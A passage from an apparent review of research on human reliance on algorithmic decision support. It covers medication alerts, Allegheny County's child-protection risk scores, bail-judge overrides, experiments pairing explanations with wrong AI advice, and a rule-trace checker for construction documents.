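In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a different system, MedGuard, at a hospital in Taiwan. The system flags drugs that don't match any diagnosis in the patient's record and suggests a diagnosis that would fit. It issued alerts on only 2.3% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGuard.

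That acceptance rate is not comparable with the rates for interaction alerts, because accepting often meant adding the suggested diagnosis to the record, which left the prescription unchanged. Acceptance also fell from 72% to 51% during the year, despite the small number of alerts. The fall could be a sign of fatigue, but a change in who was using the system could account for much of it, since the number of doctors using it grew from 17 to 44 and acceptance ranged from 97% in ophthalmology to zero in rheumatology.

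### Making alerts harder to override

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Improvements were less common in the more rigorous studies, appearing in 8 of 13 randomised trials compared with 50 of 56 other studies. Most studies did not measure patient outcomes, though seven found a benefit. So alerts can change prescribing even though doctors override most of them, and a hospital might hope to gain more by making them harder to override.

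One of the randomised trials tried this with an alert against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert was nearly a "hard stop", meaning doctors had almost no way to proceed with the order. It reduced how often doctors prescribed the two drugs together. But some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and some doctors stopped warfarin without meaning to. The researchers ended the trial early.

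## Child-protection screeners and bail judges who overrule risk scores

Some systems let an operator overrule a recommendation if a supervisor agrees, which is stricter than an alert that a doctor can dismiss with a click but looser than a hard stop that she can't get past. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, adopted this approach in 2016 for reports of child abuse and neglect. A software fault then showed wrong risk scores to staff who were deciding real cases, creating a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up.

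### What a call screener sees

When somebody reports a family to the county's hotline, a call screener records the allegation and looks up the people involved. The office then either investigates the report ("screens in") or dismisses it ("screens out"). State law requires the office to investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so staff have discretion only over the rest. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

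Staff must run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before they make a final decision. The first version, in use until November 2018, drew more than 100 facts about each child from records of child protection, jail bookings, mental health care and other services. It estimated how likely a court was to remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely somebody was to report the child again if it didn't. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the referral on a picture of a thermometer, without giving reasons.

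If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still dismiss the referral with a written justification. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) says the screener decides and the supervisor approves these dismissals. According to the county, supervisors make every final decision, with advice from the screener. Under either account, dismissing a labelled referral took more work than sending it for investigation.

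A screener needed the supervisor because she disagreed with the software. People more often escalate a case because they are unsure, as when a doctor passes on a blurred X-ray.

Staff often disagreed with the score. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated only 61% of the referrals labelled mandatory and 31% of those with low scores. Many of the mandatory referrals involved older children with long histories at the agency, and staff didn't think the new allegation sounded like abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that these children did have a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. A screener could therefore be right that an abuse investigation was a poor response even when the score was right about the danger, so De-Arteaga and colleagues warn against reading adherence to the score as trust in it.

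### Scores that were wrong by accident

The fault was in the database queries that fed the tool. Some returned zero when the true value was something else, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores from the full records and compared them with the displayed ones. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

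Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, spanning 19 months before the tool was introduced and 17 months after. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the county was legally required to investigate, or that belonged to an investigation already open.

The first check was whether staff used the tool at all. The county investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because staffing limits the number, but it chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

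The main test compares referrals that looked the same on screen. If staff had simply followed the score, they would have investigated the same share of those referrals whether the score was right or wrong.

| What the screen displayed | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All referrals with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
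| Score of 11 to 15 | As displayed, or lower | About 30% |

Staff were very good at noticing scores that were too low, but much worse at noticing scores that were too high. Referrals that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Below the top band, an inflated score had little effect on how staff treated the referral, but they followed 57% of the false mandatory labels. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a correct score of 17 is still high.

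The screeners had evidently picked up signs of real need. The investigators who visit families never see the score, yet among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others.

In this study, a "correct" score means only the score the model would have calculated from the right data. The result therefore shows that people can catch a data fault, but not that they can tell when a score based on complete and accurate data is still wrong about a family.

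The recalculation also used some records that had changed since the call, for example when staff later identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations added facts that raised the recalculated scores, the tool would appear to have underestimated the risk in investigated families, and the screeners would seem more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have mattered less than the faulty queries, but their main comparison does not separate the two effects.

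### What screeners could check

Besides the score, screeners had the call itself, which the first version of the tool ignored, and the county's records system, where they could look up the history that the faulty queries had missed. They had also done the job for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

They are unsure whether showing reasons on the screen would have helped. A line such as "earlier reports: 0" would have exposed the fault to anyone who had just read the file. But a neat list of facts might have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the file.

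The county's survey in early 2017 makes the second worry more plausible. More than 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records further when the score was high. Some had already searched, so they could have noticed a missing history. Others would have missed it because they saw no point in searching data that the score already used. Nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), the doubters' main concern was that it couldn't take a family's individual circumstances into account. The county had only 23 screener positions in 2019, so each of these percentages probably represents a small number of people.

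In the same survey, 89% said they understood what data went into the score. Interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) summarises, suggest otherwise. The screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different details to see how the score changed. The screeners decided whether to follow the tool by inferring from the allegation what was probably happening in the family.

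Screeners asked the county to include the current allegation in the second version's calculation. The designers had left it out so that the screener could weigh it separately. Adding it made staff more confident in the score, but the score and the screener now rely on more of the same evidence, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than before.

### Bail judges and the people they keep in jail

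The Allegheny screeners did better than a malfunctioning risk score, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether bail judges could do better than one that worked. The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Bail judges there decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law lets them consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The paper calls either outcome misconduct.

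The judges saw much more of how the algorithm reached its recommendations than the screeners did. Their report on each defendant showed a recommendation, two risk scores from 1 to 6 and every fact behind them, such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. The judges had training in how the algorithm calculated the scores. The report also contained information that the algorithm did not use, including the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

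Vetoes of a yes-or-no recommendation help only if more than half are justified, but nobody can count the justified ones here because, as with parole, the people kept in jail have no chance to show how they would have behaved. A simple comparison of misconduct rates would also flatter strict judges, who release only the safest defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

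cost of discretion = M(judge) − M(algorithm releasing the same share),

where M is the percentage of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the second term is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants as it does, gets a result of zero.

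The second term still includes some people whom judges jailed. The court assigns cases according to who is on shift, so different judges see similar defendants, and the researchers used this to estimate the term. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80%, and 11% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 90%, with 12% misconduct, and a third releases 95%, with 12.5%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everybody gives 13%, the estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom real judges jailed. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cutoffs.

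The method's reliability depends on how far it has to extrapolate, which was not far here because some judges released nearly everyone at most cutoffs. Without extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, because anywhere from none to all of the jailed defendants might have behaved badly if released.

With it, the estimate is 90% (standard error 6 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The 90% figure hardly changed when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges were unlikely to be accepting more minor offences to prevent serious ones.

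They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released people at random. This estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It comes from comparing the actual misconduct rate among released defendants, 15.9%, with the estimated rate if judges had released everybody, 14.7%, which could easily be a point higher or lower.

Judges who often overruled the algorithm were no more or less likely to outperform it than judges who rarely did, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have identified the better judges. The judges did differ in skill, though, since those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

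### Information, feedback and blame

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions with the model's correct score, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether people could improve on such a score. The Allegheny screeners might not have improved on it. The bail judges might have noticed a wrong score, since an incorrect count of earlier arrests could have looked inconsistent with the rest of their report.

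The settings also differed in what information people had that the software lacked. Screeners had the caller's account and the full records. Bail judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, so their extra information was mostly a few lines of text.

The better judges made better use of those lines. Both groups used the facts in the algorithm in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and finances, and less to race.

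The weaker judges also became stricter after a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. The better judges did not react measurably.

Such a hearing provides poor feedback because the judge who holds it is generally not the one who released the defendant. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular reports on released defendants who later committed misconduct. This would help judges learn which details matter, but reports of failures alone could make them jail more people. In Allegheny County, managers review overrides and staff can report scores that look wrong, though the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt that the county discounted their feedback. Neither of the two main studies measured the effect of feedback,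 so we can only guess how much it contributed.

The evidence about blame is better. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, people may ask who let him out, but if a judge jails someone who would not have offended, nobody can show the mistake. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges feeling less liable for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the same decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found by contrast that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards.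 Misconduct rates barely changed. In both studies, judges relied on the algorithm more without any sign that they had come to think it more accurate.

Fear of blame might also explain why the Allegheny screeners were so much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Investigating a family that the software rated as safe was the cautious choice, and the first version of the tool did nothing to prevent it. Screeners who dismissed a family rated as dangerous had to defend the decision in writing, and might have to defend it again if the child came to harm.

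### Changes since the first version

The second version of the Allegheny tool predicts only removal from home. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software selects an investigation by default. A "low-risk protocol" selects dismissal by default. In 2019 it applied to scores below 11 in households where every child was at least 12, and by 2024 to scores of 12 or less where every child was at least 7. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county's 2024 review reports that they regularly do. In 2019 the county wrote that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence" and that it was considering something stronger.

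De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change racial gaps in its first months. A later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, described in the county's review, estimates that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and didn't know the context, and they seldom changed their decision. This criticism is often fair, but it applies to almost any score, so it doesn't help anyone tell a wrong score from a right one.

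The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that the US Justice Department was examining the Allegheny tool after complaints of bias against families with disabilities. A lawyer for some of the families told the ABA Journal, in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, that the department had opened a formal investigation. The department declined to comment.

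The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as in use, and Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have introduced similar ones. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that favours such tools, links the one in Los Angeles to a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths, but this association doesn't show that the tool caused the fall. The city in the bail study stopped using its algorithm in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews that supplied its data.

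## Experiments that pair explanations with wrong advice

The Allegheny screeners saw wrong scores by accident. In a laboratory, researchers can give people wrong advice on purpose and compare how they respond with and without an explanation. Some studies test only correct advice, so they can't show whether an explanation informs people or merely persuades them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, lists its use of only correct advice among its limitations.

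### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of this kind in the medical journal JAMA. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour's team wanted to know whether clinicians who reviewed a faulty model's logic would notice the fault.

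The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each a cause.

The clinicians diagnosed the first two patients alone. For the next six, they also saw a model's predictions. Three of these patients were assessed by a standard model and three by a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used most. The standard model's map might highlight a cloudy area of the lung, while the age-biased model's map highlighted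 features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obviously faulty and had expected participants to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or roughly one extra mistake in the nine judgments each clinician made with it. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have reduced the harm somewhat, but they fell well short of undoing it.

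The heat maps probably did little to help or mislead clinicians. If they had simply made the models more persuasive, accuracy with the biased model should have fallen further, and it didn't. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not how it used them. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the collarbone has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's age. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so most had no particular reason to look for this.

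Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more diseases that the patients did not have. These are commission errors, and the screen showed the patient's test results, which were evidence against the model.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The participants were young, with a median age of 34, and were clinicians who decide on treatment. Other specialists might understand the heat maps better.

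### Used cars and more persuasive advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, describes a test of a newer system with written explanations instead of heat maps. The 240 participants, from Germany and Austria, had bought or evaluated used cars, but not professionally. Each looked at 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

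The researchers had GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, assess each listing from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. They chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time. Participants were split into four groups of 60, and all of them saw this verdict. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, one also saw a short written explanation, and one saw everything.

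| What the screen showed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, each explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The last column is the paper's measure of appropriate reliance. It rose by 5.1 points from the screen with the least information to the one with the most, but people also followed more of the wrong advice.

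Accuracy rose even though people followed more wrong advice, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Between the first row and the last, people followed 9.6 points more of the right advice, which added 0.75 × 9.6 = 7.2 points to their accuracy. They also followed 8.3 points more of the wrong advice, which subtracted 0.25 × 8.3 = 2.1 points, leaving a gain of 5.1 points. If the system had been right only 40% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about a point.

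The fullest screen barely changed how well people told right advice from wrong. They followed right advice 11.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice with the barest screen, and 12.8 points more often with the fullest. A gap of zero would mean they could not tell the two apart. Even with the fullest screen, people would have done better by accepting all the advice, which was right 75% of the time. They rejected about 26% of it, and only about a third of those rejections were justified.

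Before collecting data, the researchers registered four predictions about correct decisions. They tested each in the predicted direction only, with 0.05 as the threshold for significance:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations help | Supported (p = 0.025) |
| Separate verdicts help | Predicted direction, not significant (p = 0.074) |
| Separate verdicts help more when explained | Predicted direction, not significant (p = 0.304) |
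| Separate verdicts help more when they disagree | Opposite direction, not significant (p = 0.885) |

The one successful result was only barely positive. The odds of a correct decision rose by 16%, with a confidence interval from no effect to a 33% rise. The other effects may still exist, because the experiment could reliably detect only an overall difference of 3.7 points or more, and the separate verdicts raised accuracy by an estimated 2.2 points.

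The same caution applies to the wrong advice, which made up only a quarter of the cases. People rejected 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop for the separate verdicts was larger, from 41.9% to 35.8%, and statistically significant. So the experiment gives no evidence that explanations helped people spot errors, but it doesn't show that they made people worse at it.

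Showing people separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications made a difference mainly when the two agreed. People who could see the agreement followed more of the right advice (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for people who couldn't) but rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). They treated agreement as confirmation, although the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or not. Seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing, though the researchers had expected it to make people suspicious.

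Treating agreement between the two assessments as a sign of accuracy was a mistake in this experiment only because the researchers had selected listings that made agreement uninformative. In ordinary use, assessments that agree may well be right more often, and participants couldn't learn that these listings were different because nobody told them after each car whether they had judged it correctly. But both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same error twice, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

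### When people are as good as the machine

Participants in the car experiment gained by deferring to a system that was better than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the systems were also more accurate than people in the earlier studies where explanations had seemed useful. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone spotted 51%, the software alone 87%, and people who saw the software's predictions and explanations 75%. The explanations moved people closer to the software's accuracy, but the software did better on its own.

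Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which people and software did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The software, a language model of the time, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, the researchers paid an extra bonus to people who got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by accepting all of the software's answers.

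One group saw the recommendation with a confidence figure. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument for logic questions. With beer reviews, people who saw only the recommendation and confidence figure got 89% right, compared with 84% for the software and 82% for unaided people. When the words that most influenced the software were also highlighted, people got 88% right. Adding explanations did not significantly improve on confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

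In experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Poor explanations were probably not the main cause, because a person wrote all the arguments for the logic questions, including those for wrong answers. For the reviews, explanations chosen by a person did not significantly outperform those chosen by the software.

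Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the software was unsure. People agreed with the software less in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting a recommendation helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the software was wrong. Unaided people easily avoided most of the mistakes the software made on book reviews. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have learned from a few of the software's obvious mistakes to be careful with it despite its explanations.

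The wider evidence is also discouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In many of the experiments the AI was the better one, so the result doesn't mean that AI made people worse. The paper also cites a second meta-analysis, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further. Both results are averages, and the beer reviews show that a person and an AI together can do better than either alone.

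### Confidence figures

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence figures with explanations more directly. Participants used facts such as age, occupation and education to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. After each guess, they saw information from a model and chose between their own answer and the model's. Some saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people.

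When the 72 participants could not see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often whether the score was very high or close to chance. With the score shown, they switched more often when it was above 80%. Showing the score thus improved calibration, even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

Their accuracy did not improve, however. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Someone who rightly distrusts an answer the model gives with 55% confidence gains nothing by replacing it with a worse guess. When the model's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so there were few mistakes to correct by showing them the confidence figure.

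Some participants knew whether the person was married, a fact their version of the model did not use. This made no significant difference to how much people relied on the model, perhaps because the fact seldom changed the answer. On a general test, the model was right 83% of the time without it and 84% with it.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart showing how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. In principle, the chart could also show when a prediction was uncertain, because the bars would be short or conflicting. But people who saw the chart were no more accurate than people who saw nothing extra and, like them, switched about equally often at every confidence level.

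Only nine people saw the bar charts, and each comparison group was the same size. The experiment showed that people switched more often with confidence figures than with charts, but the groups were too small to show that the charts had no effect.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, attribute people's acceptance of wrong advice more to a lack of effort in reading explanations than to the explanations' content. They argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the system is competent. As a remedy, they tested cognitive forcing, which is designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept an answer.

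In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. A simulated system gave wrong suggestions a quarter of the time, always because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

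When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it immediately chose the wrong ingredient it named 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. For the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not significant.

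Overall accuracy in choosing the ingredient was also nearly the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Because people did much better with forcing when the suggestion was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, and the published averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical in general, as well as better at finding the right ingredient when the system missed it.

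Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the forcing designs significantly improved the full decision only for people who enjoy mental effort. When choosing which ingredient to remove, people who enjoy mental effort less improved almost as much as those who enjoy it more.

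The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, and the main results pool them, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works on its own. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) tested deciding first separately. Its 298 participants imagined working in a university support office and predicted from grades, exams, family background and finances whether students would graduate or drop out. Half saw a simulated system's prediction immediately, and half made their own prediction first.

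Deciding first significantly increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction about 1.6 times, both with and without explanations. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the system's prediction. They also cite an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with a system less often when they decided first, so the effect may depend on the task or the people.

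Participants in the meal experiment could see the whole meal, so a person who had noticed the rice on the plate could tell that the system had missed it. Nobody in the student task could tell from a student's record that he would graduate. The explanations in that task could not have exposed an error either, because the researchers built them from the three facts that best supported the prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

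The result is also less certain than it would seem from the number of participants, because everyone saw the same 15 students and the system was wrong about only four of them. Participants received a fixed payment, regardless of their accuracy. But if deciding first does change how people treat wrong advice, the many experiments that measure reliance by having people decide first may not reflect how people rely on advice in ordinary workplaces.

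### Reasons that are cheap to check

Defenders of explanations argue that many experiments have tested the wrong kind. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld hold that explanations may reduce overreliance when they make the answer easy to check. This would account for several of the failures. A heat map gives a doctor no quick way to confirm pneumonia, and a paragraph about a car's mileage and paintwork doesn't reveal what similar cars sell for. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* draws the same distinction for its own results, where the explanations described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

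The argument also fits the Army's convoy experiment, where a message from command could quickly refute the reason on the screen.

The meal experiment shows that a quick check does not always stop people from following wrong advice. The ordinary explanation screen listed the ingredients that the system had recognised next to the picture of the meal. When the system was wrong, the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the list. Comparing the list with the picture takes seconds, yet people followed most of the wrong suggestions. Some may not have known which ingredient mattered, since unaided people identified it only about half the time. Others may never have compared the two, which would explain why waiting or deciding first helped.

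In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026), 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty figure. Participants could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose either to use the verdict or to call for more research.

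One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and a third saw no real explanation. For the windmill claim, the documents showed that someone had shortened a quotation. The full quotation said that a badly placed windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader could check this without knowing anything about wind power.

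| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

All three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The differences in reliance between the groups were not significant, so neither kind of explanation measurably helped or hurt. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. More people probably opened the documents here because they were on the same screen, though the participants were also paid and had few other demands on their attention.

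The last column shows that people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, presumably because they felt they already knew enough. That did no measurable harm here, but it could if an explanation misrepresented its sources. Some participants checked the explanation against the documents and judged the system less trustworthy when the two did not match.

The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. To measure that, Warren and colleagues would need another group that saw verdicts without documents. The choice of answers also made caution easy, because participants could call for more research without having to do it. In a trial run that asked whether each claim was true, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the model. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people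 would engage with the AI. A fact-checker with time to read two short documents may have little need for the model's verdict.

People who are given documents also have to judge them. The researchers had removed the names of the sources so that participants' existing opinions of those sources wouldn't affect the experiment. Participants looked for other signs of quality, and some found a document more credible because it contained statistics.

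## Recorded rule traces and reasons written by language models

In most of the laboratory experiments, researchers chose what the explanation contained, but designers of a working system built on a language model have to decide where its reasons come from. In one design, the model only extracts facts, fixed rules turn them into a decision, and the software records each step, much as MYCIN did. In the other, the model makes the decision and writes the reasons for it.

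### A checker for construction documents

*Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) describes software that helps reviewers find conflicts between a planned building's drawings, its specifications and the product sheets that contractors submit. Each rule lists the facts needed to check it. A language model looks for those facts in the documents, and the software records each one as verified, violated, missing or uncertain, with a confidence between 0 and 1 and the page it came from.

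Fixed code then works out the result. If any fact is violated, the result is "does not meet". Otherwise, a missing fact makes it "missing information", and an uncertain fact makes it "uncertain". The result is "meets" only if every fact is verified. No model takes part in this step, so the same facts always give the same result.

Suppose a rule requires a door to match the specification in fire rating and width. The trace consists of the rule, the result and a line for each fact. Here are the lines for two different doors:

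| Door | Fact | Required | Found | State | Confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fire rating | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | Verified | 0.93 | Specification p. 212, product sheet p. 3 |
| A | Width | 36 inches | Nothing | Missing | 1.0 | None |
| B | Fire rating | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | Violated | 0.65 | Specification p. 212, product sheet p. 3 |
| B | Width | 36 inches | 36 inches | Verified | 0.97 | Specification p. 213, product sheet p. 3 |

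Door A has the right fire rating, but the model found no width. The result is therefore unresolved, and the software labels it "missing information" and sends it to a reviewer. The 1.0 beside the missing width is easy to misread as certainty that the product sheet omits the width. The software inserts that value automatically when the model returns nothing.

Door B fails. The software also sends a result to a reviewer if any fact has a confidence below 0.8 or no source, so the 0.65 puts door B in the queue as well. The result stays "does not meet" while it waits. The reviewer can open page 3 of the product sheet and check whether the model misread a 90 as a 60. If the software had changed the result to "uncertain", she would not have known that it had found a specific problem.

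This trace is much easier to check than a paragraph of reasons, but nobody knows yet whether it helps. Mushkani and colleagues built the trace format but did not evaluate it. The outputs in their experiment did not link individual findings to pages, so the researchers could not score whether a trace pointed to the right place. They also did not have any reviewers use a trace.

The test of the decisions used 160 tasks from 29 construction projects, with answers from experts. The model received excerpts from up to 12 pages and at most four images. In the first six projects, the software chose the right result 40% of the time with four images of whole pages, and 51% of the time with one whole page and three close-ups. In the other 23 projects, four whole pages did better, at 56% compared with 51%, though that difference could be due to chance. Close-ups make small print legible but show fewer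 pages, which matters when the conflict is between two documents. A fact marked as missing may therefore be on a page that the model was not given.

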